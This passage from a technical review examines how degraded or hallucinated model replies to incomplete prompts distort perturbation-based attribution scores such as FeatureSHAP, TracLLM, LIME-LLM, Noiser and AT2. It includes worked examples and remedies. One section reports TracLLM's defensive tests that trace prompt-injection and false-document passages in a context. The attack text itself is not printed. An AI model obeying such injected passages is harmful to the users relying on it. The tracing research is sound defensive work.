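| summary, Qwen 7B | 284 / 186 | 0.021 / 0.019 | 0.054 / 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.194 / 0.180 |
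| summary, Qwen 32B | 203 / 143 | 0.017 / 0.017 | 0.041 / 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.194 / 0.166 |
| summary, GPT-4.1-nano | 217 / 148 | 0.034 / 0.035 | 0.097 / 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.181 / 0.190 |

In all 16 tests, FeatureSHAP's median was 0 and its scores were significantly lower than both TokenSHAP's and the random scores. Random scores that add up to 1 give each feature an equal share on average, so a mean near 0.17 only indicates that a typical prompt had about six features.

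The comparison with GPT-5-mini is closer. GPT-5-mini had the lower mean in three of the eight cross-sample tests, although the paired significance test favoured FeatureSHAP in six. GPT-5-mini never ran the explained model on a perturbed prompt. The paper acknowledges that GPT-5-mini can recognise inserted text because it doesn't fit its surroundings. A method can therefore get a low Noise Score without measuring anything about the explained model.

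The filter also discarded most cases. About 990 programming tasks and 795 functions remained after the limit on features. The nonsensical sentence changed the output in roughly 60% to 87% of these cases, depending on the model and task, and the cross-sample text in roughly 77% to 95%. Many of these changes may have been trivial, such as a renamed variable. But the filter keeps the prompts whose outputs are least sensitive to irrelevant text, and deletion may also cause the fewest problems on those prompts.

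### Why the inserted text scores zero

The test's settings appear to guarantee FeatureSHAP's good result. The paper reports a sampling ratio of 0, at which the method evaluates only the leave-one-out prompts. Deleting the inserted text restores the original prompt. The filter has already established that the original prompt produces the same output, so the similarity is 1, the highest possible value.

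Write z for the inserted feature, n for the number of original features and v₋ᵢ for the similarity after deleting feature i. The difference of means for z is

$$\phi_z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_{-i}-1$$

This score is never above zero, because no similarity exceeds 1. It is also the lowest or tied for lowest in the prompt, because the features keep their leave-one-out ranking at this ratio.

The paper then normalises the scores. Neither version gives a formula, but both describe scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Dividing by the total alone can't produce these, because the raw scores at a ratio of 0 add up to zero. Subtracting the lowest score from all of them before dividing would work, and so would setting negative scores to zero. Both rules give the inserted feature exactly 0. Taking absolute values would usually give it a positive score, which is hard to reconcile with medians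 of 0.

In the planet prompt, the bee sentence would pass the filter because the model returns the same array with or without it. The raw scores at a ratio of 0 are 0.70 for the task, −0.05 for the format instruction and −0.65 for the bees. Subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the total gives 0.69, 0.31 and 0. Now suppose that errors in the replies to the other two leave-one-out prompts swap their values, 0.1 and 0.6. The task then scores 0.31 and the format instruction 0.69, which is the wrong order. The explanation would still get a perfect Noise Score, because the bee sentence scores 0.

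The leave-one-out reading fits the 2026 version of the paper better than an exact Shapley calculation does. That version says that a ratio of 0 means using only the essential combinations. It also reports an average of seven coalitions per prompt for code generation and five for summaries, whereas seven features have 128 coalitions in all. One passage does suggest an exact calculation, because it justifies the limit of 12 features by saying that exact Shapley values would take up to 4,096 coalitions per prompt. If the researchers did evaluate every coalition in the injection tests, the low scores would be much better evidence.

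On that reading, the small non-zero means need another explanation. The model may have given different outputs to the same prompt despite greedy decoding, the software may have failed to restore the original text exactly, or all the features may have tied, which would make the divisor zero. The published figures don't distinguish between these possible causes, none of which involves hallucinated or malformed replies to incomplete prompts.

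The comparison with TokenSHAP has a related flaw. TokenSHAP deletes one token of the inserted text at a time, which leaves a damaged sentence in the prompt instead of restoring the original. The filter doesn't guarantee that the output stays the same after such a deletion. The scores of the inserted tokens then add up, and they can't offset each other because none can be negative after normalisation. FeatureSHAP would therefore have an advantage even if both methods were equally noisy.

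The paper also recommends low sampling ratios to people who build programming tools, on the grounds that attribution quality remains competitive. The injection tests can't support that advice if the low ratio itself guarantees the result.

A more demanding version of the test would add the irrelevant text to every coalition and compare the values with and without it. The planet prompt has four such pairs:

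| Features kept besides the bees | Value without bees | Value with bees |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| task | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| format | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| task, format | 1 | 1 |

The filter fixes only the last pair, which is also the only pair that a ratio of 0 uses to compare the prompt with and without the bees. The third pair shows that the model is inventing content. The average absolute difference over the four pairs is 0.075. Absolute differences are better here because positive and negative differences can cancel in an ordinary score. They would still not detect a bias that affects both members of a pair equally.

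### Repeated runs

An analyst can repeat the whole attribution and report how much each score varies. To find the source of the variation, the analyst can collect new replies for the same coalitions, which isolates decoding noise. Drawing new coalitions while reusing stored replies isolates sampling error, but this requires a store of replies larger than any one sample.

Suppose the planet prompt's format instruction is sent alone, and its value is 0.4 in the third of runs where the model lists planets and 0.1 in the rest. The instruction's Shapley value is then 0.35 in a third of runs and 0.25 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.047. If the model lists planets every time, the score doesn't vary, even though every run contains the error. Greedy decoding can likewise make an occasional invention appear in every run, which reduces the measured noise to zero.

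More runs also make the noise estimate more precise. If the variation is roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, and one from 20 runs by about a sixth.

If a language model chooses the features, repeated runs must include that step, because the model may choose different features each time and their scores would not be directly comparable. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* reports that its splitter, run ten times on each programming task, produced the most common division of that task in 86% of runs on average. All ten divisions were identical for at least half of the tasks, but for the least stable task the most common division appeared only twice. The paper lists randomness in the models' outputs as a threat to validity that greedy decoding only partly addresses.

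### Agreement with exact scores

For a short prompt, an analyst can evaluate every coalition and compare the resulting scores with a sampled estimate. Horovicz and Goldshmidt did this in their sampling-ratio experiment, using the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores.

This measure detects only sampling error. The reference and estimated scores both depend on how the model responds to incomplete prompts, so an array it invents distorts both equally. If the replies are stored, agreement at a ratio of 1 is perfect no matter how many of them are degraded.

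Cosine similarity can also stay high when individual scores are far off. If replies without the task count as 0, the correct scores for the planet prompt are 0.80, 0.20 and 0. The systematic bias changes them to 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The format instruction's score is then 75% too high, but the cosine similarity is still 0.97. Giving all three features the same score, which explains nothing, would reach 0.70. The largest error in any single score, here 0.15, is more informative.

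### Harmless rewording

Even a harmless edit can change a model's answer, so a change after a deletion doesn't prove that the deleted content mattered. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) study this problem in counterfactual prompting, where researchers change one factor in a prompt and measure how the output changes. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the changes after the gender swap don't by themselves show gender bias.

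Yang and colleagues argue that every edit is a compound treatment. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender but also the exact words, and the model may react to either. They therefore compare the targeted edit with a paraphrase of the same prompt. For prompt p, targeted edit p′ and paraphrase p″, they calculate

$$\Delta=d(p,p')-d(p,p'')$$

where d measures how far apart the model's answers are. They then test whether Δ is above zero on average across many prompts. For d, they favour measures that compare the probabilities of all the answer options, since an edit can shift these considerably without changing which option comes first.

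The paraphrase should change about as many tokens as the targeted edit does. With Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens reversed 6% of the answers to one medical question, and paraphrases that changed 60% reversed 14%. Comparing a small targeted edit with a heavily edited paraphrase would therefore understate the edit's effect, and comparing a large edit with a lightly edited paraphrase would overstate it.

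Yang and colleagues applied the comparison to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that researchers had used to show that models react to gender and writing style. They tested all 120 combinations of four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five measures. Only five combinations showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, all with the smaller model and an edit that added expressive language.

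The comparison can still detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after paraphrasing. In short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but rarely changed the final answer.

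Yang and colleagues also compared the MedPerturb edits with repeated runs, drawing ten answers to each prompt. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than the variation between runs. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer significant when the edits were compared with paraphrases instead. Variation between repeated runs may also understate the noise in attribution scores, but this is a conjecture, because they measured changes in answers, not attribution scores.

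An analyst could adapt the comparison to leave-one-out by paraphrasing the full prompt 20 times, each time changing as many tokens as the deletion removes. The deletion would change the output more than all 20 paraphrases by luck 1 time in 21, or just under 5%. Testing ten features at once would require a stricter threshold for each, such as 0.5%, which takes at least 199 paraphrases.

This would separate a feature's effect from the model's general sensitivity to wording, but not from the damage that deletion does, because a deletion may leave a fragment while a paraphrase is still a complete and natural prompt. Paraphrases can also alter the meaning slightly. Yang and colleagues point out that this makes their test conservative, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that a factor has no effect.

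Another option is to reword the prompt while keeping its features, recalculate the scores and compare them. Suppose the format instruction in the planet prompt becomes "Give the answer as a JSON array". The base answer stays the same, but when the model sees only the new instruction, it lists colours instead of planets, so the value of that reply falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The Shapley values change from 0.70, 0.35 and −0.05 to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which shows that the scores depended on an invented list. If the model invents planets under both wordings, the scores stay stable and the comparison does not detect the problem.

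### Counting degraded outputs

None of these measures shows how many replies were degraded. To count them, an analyst can use a program to detect malformed replies and have a person or another model judge whether the rest are off-task or hallucinated. Applying the same checks to repeated replies to the full prompt gives a baseline rate of degraded replies.

The papers on TokenSHAP and FeatureSHAP report no such count. The discussion of threats to validity in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* doesn't mention hallucinated or malformed outputs. The 2026 version acknowledges that removing a whole feature can create an input unlike the training data, which may make the scores less stable. It treats this problem as inherent in methods that perturb inputs.

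The paper comes closest to discussing broken outputs when it explains why FeatureSHAP doesn't run the generated programs on test cases. The original and perturbed programs might both fail, and the two failures would look the same. That is a good reason to avoid a pass-or-fail value, but it doesn't show how often the perturbed programs were broken.

A simple percentage can mislead, because some replies count far more than others. With ten features there are 1,024 coalitions. If the model gives degraded replies only when it sees at most one feature, 11 replies are degraded, or 1.1%. A better measure weights each reply by its influence on feature i's score. Write wᵢ(S) for the weight of coalition S in that score and D for the set of coalitions with degraded replies. The weighted share is

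$$\frac{\sum_{S\in D}|w_i(S)|}{\sum_{S}|w_i(S)|}$$

For the Shapley value, this share is 15%. For the Banzhaf value it is still 1.1%, and for leave-one-out it is zero.

The Shapley weights also limit how much degraded replies can distort a score. In this example, the weights of the 11 degraded replies add up to 0.3, ignoring signs. If none of these replies' values is off by more than 0.4 and the other replies have no errors, no score can be off by more than 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. To justify the 0.4, an analyst would need to state the ideal against which errors are measured.

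The count also depends on how well the checks work. A model that judges replies will miss some hallucinations and reject some good replies, but the analyst can correct the overall share by checking a sample by hand:

$$\text{actual share}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

If the judge flags 80% of degraded replies, 5% of sound ones, and 35% of all replies, then about 40% of replies are actually degraded. This correction doesn't identify which replies the judge got wrong, so it can't fix the weighted share unless the judge is equally accurate for coalitions of every size.

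### Corrupting the outputs on purpose

The most direct test would replace a known fraction of the replies with degraded ones and measure how the scores change. The analyst would first evaluate every coalition of a short prompt and store replies that are acceptable under a stated ideal. They would then replace some of these replies, apply the value function to the new ones and recalculate the scores. They would report the average and largest change in the unnormalised scores, and the number of feature pairs that change order. Repeating this with different replies and larger fractions would show how much corruption an explanation can tolerate.

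As a small example with the planet prompt, suppose that replies written without the task are correctly valued at 0, and that the analyst replaces one of the seven replies other than the base answer with an empty reply, also valued at 0.

| Features kept in the affected prompt | Shapley values of task, format and bees |
|---|---|
| no replacement | 0.80, 0.20, 0 |
| task | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| task, format | 0.63, 0.03, 0.33 |
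| task, bees | 0.70, 0.40, −0.10 |
| any of the other four | 0.80, 0.20, 0 |

The task always has the highest score, but one replacement moves the bee sentence above the format instruction. Four of the seven replacements make no difference because the original replies already had a value of 0. A hallucinated reply that resembles the base answer would affect exactly those four. The test should therefore use several kinds of degraded reply, preferably ones the model produced for other incomplete prompts.

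The linearity of the Shapley value predicts the average result. If each reply except the base answer has probability q of being replaced by one with value c, the expected score of feature i is

$$(1-q)\,\phi_i+\frac{q\,(1-c)}{n}$$

where φᵢ is its score without corruption and the base answer has a value of 1. Random corruption therefore pulls all the scores towards one another. With q at 0.25 and c at 0, the planet scores become 0.68, 0.23 and 0.08 on average. The ranking survives on average, but the table shows that it can change in a single run.

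Real degraded outputs are unlikely to occur at random, so a test with only random corruption could make an attribution method look safer than it is. The analyst should also run a test that corrupts only the prompts that lack the task, where real failures probably concentrate. In the planet prompt, the bias that adds 0.3 to two such replies moves 0.15 from the task to the format instruction instead of evening out the scores.

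No published study appears to have run this test on language-model attributions. Researchers have added normally distributed noise to coalition values, but that bypasses the reply and the value function, which together determine how large an error a hallucination causes. The test wouldn't require many queries, since ten features need only 1,024 replies. Once the analyst has stored those replies and a collection of degraded replies, each new round of corruption needs only new similarity scores.

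## Ways to reduce the effect

An analyst can change the perturbed prompts, the number of replies collected for each, the treatment of bad replies, or the rule that combines the values. Only changing the prompts can prevent bad replies. The other changes limit how much they affect the scores.

### Larger units and a fixed task

Deleting whole sentences instead of tokens leaves fewer broken fragments and needs far fewer coalitions. Four sentences have only 16 coalitions, however many tokens they contain. However, the scores are less detailed. Using larger units also doesn't restore missing information. The planet prompt's features were already sentences, and the model still invented arrays.

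*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts with large units and splits only the important ones. To find the K passages in a long context that contributed most to a response, it halves the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups, then scores the groups and keeps the K best. It halves those and repeats the process until each group is a single passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, it scores at most ten groups at once. On long documents from the MuSiQue dataset, it took 404 seconds per response. Estimating Shapley values for the individual passages from 20 random orders took 1,876 seconds and was about equally precise. The method may drop a decisive passage early if its group also contains a passage with the opposite effect.

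Units can also group text by meaning instead of position. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) clusters similar documents to reduce the computation needed to value the sources behind a summary. In a prompt, treating two copies of an instruction as one feature would prevent leave-one-out from scoring both at zero.

A remedy that takes less computation is to keep the task in every prompt, as TracLLM and ContextCite both do with the user's question. In the planet example, fixing the task leaves four coalitions, none of which produces an invented array. The format instruction then scores 0.40 and the bee sentence 0. The task itself gets no score, but analysts seldom need one to know that it mattered.

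### Fluent replacements

If the task needs an attribution score, the analyst can replace it instead of deleting it. For example, if "Name the three primary colours" replaces the question about planets, the model returns an array of colours. That reply gets a low value, and the model does not have to invent a task.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to text classifiers. For each text, it draws 20 masks that select which words to replace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces those words and leaves the rest unchanged. For half of the masks, it must choose words that preserve the classifier's label, and for the other half, words that push the classifier towards a different label. A weighted linear fit to the classifier's outputs then gives each original word a score, as in LIME.

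One objection to fluent rewriting is that it can change vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the linear fit can't separate their effects on the classifier. This can happen with LLiMe, an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase the text freely. To avoid this, Mihaila and colleagues fix the mask first, generate exactly one text for it, and keep every unmasked word. They call this rule "Single Mask–Single Sample".

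This confines the changes to known positions, but it answers only part of the objection, because a replacement still removes one meaning and adds another. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review will usually change the classifier's output more than replacing it with "long", so the score of "terrible" depends on the new word. Similarly, replacing the task in a prompt with "Name the four largest planets" hardly changes the reply, so the original task gets almost no credit.

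Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers with 150 correctly labelled texts, 50 from each of three datasets. They compared the scores with words that people had marked as justifying the label. The table gives the ROC-AUC before the slash and the PR-AUC after it. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. The PR-AUC is high when the top-ranked words are mostly marked ones. Of the methods in the table, only Integrated Gradients needs access to the classifier's internals.

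| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |
| SHAP | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.391 / 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |

The paper emphasises ROC-AUC gains of 34% to 135% over LIME and attributes LIME's results to nonsensical text. But pure noise would give a ROC-AUC close to 0.5, and LIME scored 0.255 on grammatical errors. A score that low means the ranking was informative but reversed, which could happen if the scores referred to the wrong class. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.664 for toxic language and 0.745 for grammatical errors, both better than LIME-LLM. The published figures can't confirm this explanation, but the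 sentiment result also fits it, because that test had equal numbers of positive and negative texts and scoring one fixed class would reverse about half of the rankings.

LIME-LLM outperforms SHAP, which also deletes words, by 0.05 to 0.15 in ROC-AUC, a smaller but more credible lead. However, SHAP had the better PR-AUC on sentiment. The comparison with LLiMe supports the rule about masks, except on toxic language, where LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

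Agreement with human markings also doesn't show that the classifier used the marked words. When LIME-LLM tries to change the label, it preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The scores may therefore partly reflect prior expectations about which words matter, which would increase their agreement with the human markings. The results also depend on which language model fills the gaps. With GPT-4.1, the ROC-AUC on sentiment fell from 0.681 to 0.578.

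With Claude, the 150 explanations took 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each. Explaining a language model would also require its reply to each of the 20 altered prompts. Mihaila and colleagues did not test generative models, and both of their instructions for filling gaps refer to a label, which free text doesn't have.

### Bounded noise

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, leave the words alone and disturb the embeddings that represent them inside the model. For each token, a search finds the largest amount of random noise that the model tolerates before it predicts a different next token. The smallest of these amounts, k_min, then serves as the noise level for every token. Write p(X) for the probability of the original next token y, **n** for a random vector, and X with the superscript i for the prompt with k_min · **n** added to token i alone. The score is

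$$s_i=p(X)-p\bigl(X^{(i)}\bigr)$$

Even the most sensitive token tolerates the level k_min, so the model's top prediction should stay the same. The method therefore measures small drops in confidence and does not require interpreting degraded replies.

Unlike LIME-LLM, Noiser has been tested on generative models. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, but did not have them write free replies to the noisy prompts. The models completed factual statements, predicted a word related to an earlier one despite a distracting sentence in between, and continued biographies by ten tokens. The researchers compared Noiser with nine baselines: two attention-based methods, five gradient-based methods, LIME, and occlusion, which hides parts of the input and measures the loss of confidence.

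The faithfulness measure hides parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score and records how the probability of the output changes. A result of 0 means the scores are no better than random ones. In a separate test on the factual statements, Llama-3.3-70B predicted the completion from only the highest-scoring half of the words. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | Facts | Related words | Biographies | Completions guessed |
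|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 | 45% |
| occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 51% |
| input × gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 31% |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 | 39% |

Noiser had the highest faithfulness for every model on every task. But the faithfulness measure perturbs embeddings, much as Noiser does, which may favor Noiser. In a comparison of noise levels on the factual statements, even a fixed level with no bound scored 1.09, well above every baseline. Adding the bound raised this to 1.81, so the bound accounts for only part of the lead. Scaling the noise by its expected length did almost as well as the bound, at 1.72, and did better for both Gemma models. The results for related words probably contain a copying error, since eight of the nine baselines have identical figures for the two Gemma models.

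Occlusion did better than Noiser on the guessing test, which doesn't perturb inputs the way Noiser does. Milder perturbations therefore may not always give better explanations.

Another limitation is that Noiser measures how sensitive the model is to a slight disturbance of a token, which may not be a good guide to what the model would do without that token. The method needs the model's embeddings and probabilities, so it doesn't work on models that return only text. Its search takes ten steps per token, so a 20-token prompt needs 200 runs before the method computes any scores.

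### Several replies per coalition

An analyst who can't avoid degraded outputs can average several replies to each prompt to remove some of the randomness. Naudot and colleagues define a coalition's value as this average, taken over any chosen number of replies.

Suppose the replies to one perturbed prompt have an average output error b and a variance σ², and the prompt's value enters a feature's score with weight w. With m independent replies, the prompt contributes a mean squared error of

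$$w^2\left(b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right)$$

Only the second term depends on m. Averaging divides the variance from decoding noise by m but leaves the systematic error b unchanged.

In the earlier case, the format instruction alone gets a value of 0.4 in the third of replies where the model lists planets and 0.1 in the rest, so the average is 0.2 and σ is 0.14. If the analyst's ideal value is 0 because the task is missing, b is 0.2. The table shows how this one prompt affects the format instruction's Shapley value, where w is 1/3.

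| Replies averaged | Standard deviation | Systematic error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Using more than four replies helps little. The small standard deviation could even mislead a user into thinking the score is accurate.

Repeated replies are most useful when the analyst has already evaluated every coalition. If the analyst samples random orders of arrival instead, new orders are a better use of the same queries. If τ² is the variance of a feature's marginal contribution between orders, then with P orders and m fresh replies per prompt, the variance of the score is (τ² + 2σ²/m)/P. When Pm is fixed at B, this equals (mτ² + 2σ²)/B, which is smallest when m is 1.

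When every coalition is included, it helps to collect more replies for nearly empty and nearly full prompts, because the Shapley formula gives them more weight. With ten features, equal noise on every prompt and 5,120 queries, five replies per prompt give each Shapley value a variance of 0.0093σ². The best allocation uses about 70 replies for each one-feature prompt and one or two for each five-feature prompt, which lowers the variance to about 0.0011σ². This doesn't reduce the systematic errors, which are probably largest on the same nearly empty prompts.

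If a language model judges the replies, its judgements also vary. Judging the same reply again reduces only the noise from judging, while sampling and judging a new reply reduces the sampling noise too. Where token probabilities are available, using them to score a fixed answer avoids sampling noise without repeated runs.

### Discarding degraded outputs or giving them a floor

Discarding degraded replies before calculating the scores can remove all information about a feature's influence. If every reply without feature a is degraded, only coalitions that contain a remain, and there are none without it to compare them with.

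If a is always present, a linear fit can determine the sum of its constant term and a's weight, but not how to divide that sum between them. A fit that favours zero weights, like ContextCite's, would assign the whole sum to the constant and set a's weight to zero. The most important feature would then appear irrelevant, and the software might give no warning.

Discarding only some of the replies causes a subtler bias. Suppose a filter rejects off-task lists, and the format instruction alone yields planets in a third of replies. The filter keeps only those replies, so the prompt's average value rises from 0.2 to 0.4. It has selected replies for their resemblance to the base answer, which is what the value is supposed to measure. Querying the model again until it gives an acceptable reply has the same effect. Retrying does little harm only when the reply failed by chance, such as from a connection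 error.

Giving each degraded reply a fixed low value, or floor, keeps its coalition in the calculation. The table shows both treatments applied to the original planet values.

| Treatment | Task | Format | Bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep every value | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| discard every reply without the task | unknown | 0.40 | 0 |
| floor of 0 for every reply without the task | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
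| floor of 0 for the array of bee facts only | 0.73 | 0.33 | −0.07 |

The last row represents a filter that rejects the bee facts as off-task but passes the invented planets. Although it corrects a real error, it moves the bee sentence's score further from zero, because the two invented arrays had partly offset each other and the filter removed only one. Analysts should therefore apply a floor using a rule that treats similar failures alike, such as one based on whether the prompt contained the task.

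The floor's level is also a choice. If every reply without the task gets a value of f, the task's Shapley value is 0.8 − f and the other scores don't change. A similarity scale has an obvious floor of 0, but ContextCite's logit scale has no lowest value. Lowering the floor there from a probability of one in a thousand to one in a million would raise the task's score by 6.9.

With a floor, every failure also counts as strong evidence that the missing feature mattered. In the number-list example, the comma would score high even if the analyst only wanted to know where the numbers came from.

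When neither treatment is clearly right, the analyst can flag the degraded replies and publish the scores with and without the floor. For the planet prompt, the ranking is the same either way, so a user can rely on the ranking more than on the exact scores.

### Fits that resist outliers

Changing the rule that combines the values is another option. Banzhaf weighting, for example, tolerates more total error than the Shapley value. A linear fit can instead use the Huber loss, which limits the pull of any single value. For a difference r between the observed and fitted values, the loss is

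$$h_\tau(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le\tau\\ \tau|r|-\tfrac12\tau^2 & |r|>\tau\end{cases}$$

The Huber loss treats errors up to a threshold τ the same way as ordinary least squares. Beyond τ, the loss grows linearly, so a larger error has no more influence on the fit.

In an earlier example with 32 evenly balanced coalitions, one damaged context lowered a logit by 9.2 and moved every score by 0.58. With ten features, τ = 1 and no other errors, the Huber fit would reduce that shift to about 0.10. The threshold has to suit the scale of the outputs. Similarities between 0 and 1 rarely differ from the fit by more than 1, so with τ = 1 the Huber loss would usually give the same fit as least squares.

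*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) compared OLS and Huber fits on six datasets by searching for observations whose removal would reverse the sign of a coefficient. Reversing a sign in the Huber fit required removing considerably more observations. The paper adds that this advantage depends on extreme values and may not appear in well-behaved data. It did not study attribution scores.

Robust regression may not correct the errors that arise when a model repeatedly invents the same task, because these errors are not isolated outliers. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (2020) analyses regression methods that tolerate many corrupted observations, but its argument relies on the errors having a median of zero. If the model lists planets whenever the prompt contains only the format instruction, the errors on those prompts are all positive, and a robust regression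 may fit them as a real effect.

Such fits can also reject genuine effects. Suppose the value is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3, but a fit that minimises absolute differences gives all three a score of zero, because a constant 0 matches seven of the eight coalitions exactly and the only successful reply is treated as an outlier. Forcing the fit to match the full prompt's value, as Kernel SHAP does, would rule out this result.

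### Averaging only the largest contributions

TracLLM does the opposite and focuses on unusually large values. It adds passages in random orders, as in an ordinary Shapley estimate, but averages only the largest 20% of each passage's contributions to the probability of the response, or the largest four if it uses 20 orders. Wang and colleagues call this denoising.

They explain the rule with the question of who is taller, Alice or Charlie. One passage says that Alice is taller than Bob, and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. The second passage helps only when the first is already present, which happens in half of the orders. If it then raises the answer's probability by 1, its Shapley value is 0.5. The average of its largest contributions is close to 1, which distinguishes it more clearly from irrelevant passages.

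Wang and colleagues inserted malicious passages into a context and checked whether the method found them. Denoising improved precision and recall only slightly when the passages contained hidden instructions (prompt injection). In a test on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, five false documents misled the model, and denoising raised both precision and recall from 0.78 to 0.90.

TracLLM's overall results are harder to attribute to this rule, because the full method also combines scores from leave-one-out, Shapley values and a test of each passage alone. In the main prompt-injection test on MuSiQue, TracLLM's precision was 0.94. ContextCite reached 0.72 with a similar amount of computation, but testing each passage alone also reached 0.94, in about four seconds. Testing passages alone fails when two passages have an effect only together. With GPT-4o-mini and pairs of malicious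 passages of this kind, it found 14% of the malicious passages in the prompt-injection test, while TracLLM found 95%. These runs used BLEU to compare the model's replies because probabilities were unavailable, so the approach can work with generated text, at least when the question stays in the prompt.

The rule suits an investigator who wants to find a few decisive passages and doesn't need their scores to add up. In the example about height, both passages score close to 1, for a total of about 2, but together they raise the probability by only 1, so efficiency fails. Linearity fails too, because the largest contributions in a table with errors may come from different orders than in the correct table. The investigator can then no longer calculate the effect of the output errors separately.

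The rule can also make a passage with no effect appear influential. Suppose the passage's 20 measured contributions vary randomly around zero with standard deviation σ. Their ordinary average is zero in expectation, but the average of the four largest is about 1.3σ. Drawing more orders doesn't remove this bias. A hallucinated reply is also more likely to enter the average if it happens to resemble the base answer. Denoising is therefore a poor choice for free-text replies with a lot of decoding noise, unless the important passages' effects are much larger than the noise.

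### Learning from attention weights

The remaining remedy is to do most of the deletions in advance. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, which predicts the effect of deletions from a model's attention weights. These weights show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it generates text. A model computes many sets of them in parallel, in units called heads, and some heads predict influence much better than others.

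AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head h in each layer l. The score of a part s of the prompt is

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,A_{lh}(s)$$

where A is the attention that the head pays to s, averaged over the tokens of the response. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples, removed random parts of each prompt 32 times, and measured the probability of the original response. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these probabilities on the logit scale.

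The training therefore takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, each new explanation needs no deletions and takes less than half the time of a single run. A method that uses 32 deletions per explanation would reach the same total after 2,000 explanations, and one that uses 256 would reach it after 250. AT2 suits someone who has to explain many responses from the same model, but not someone with a single prompt.

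Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets of summaries and answers. They also used it to trace a reasoning model's final answers back to its intermediate steps. AT2 performed about as well as linear fits that used many deletions for each response. Averaging the attention of all heads worked much worse for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions were almost as good as those learned from the task itself.

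The new prompt stays intact, so no degraded output can enter its explanation directly. But the coefficients still come from prompts with parts missing. A degraded output on one training prompt has little influence among 64,000 measurements, but a disruption that occurs in the same way across many prompts could distort the coefficients. This is a conjecture, and the main tests couldn't detect such an error because they also measured the effects of deletions. The researchers did avoid one source of damage during training by blocking the model's attention to the removed parts instead of cutting them out of the text. Hase and colleagues had found that blocking attention was less harmful for classifiers.

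Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on predicting the effects of deletions. They took 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with several passages of which only two were relevant, kept the passages with the highest AT2 scores, and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they chose the passages with a linear fit to 32 deletions per question.

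## What the explanations can support

When a sentence in a prompt gets a high attribution score, a user may conclude that the sentence caused the answer. That conclusion depends on four premises: the perturbed outputs show the effect of removing the sentence, the value function ranks those outputs correctly, the analyst evaluated enough coalitions, and the score measures what the user wants to know.

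### From a high score to a cause

Degraded outputs most undermine the premise that deleting a sentence removes only its content. If the reply changes by more than decoding noise can explain, the analyst knows the deletion caused the change. To conclude that the sentence's content mattered, the analyst must also rule out that the change came from damage the deletion did to the rest of the prompt.

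The ranking may also be unreliable, because the value function has to compare replies that don't answer the same question. Word overlap, for example, scored a sentence about Madrid above the correct answer, "Paris". An analyst can check whether the value function orders replies sensibly by ranking some of them by hand, without running the model again.

Degraded outputs can make coalition values more erratic, which makes the attributions less precise for the same number of coalitions. If the standard deviation of a feature's marginal contributions doubles, the analyst needs four times as many random orders for the same precision.

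A Shapley value can fail to measure what the user wants to know even when every reply is sound. The user usually wants to know how a sentence affected the reply to the full prompt, whereas a Shapley value averages the sentence's effect over many prompts that the user never wrote. Degraded outputs probably widen this gap, since they occur mostly in response to those other prompts.

### Token noise in simulated choices

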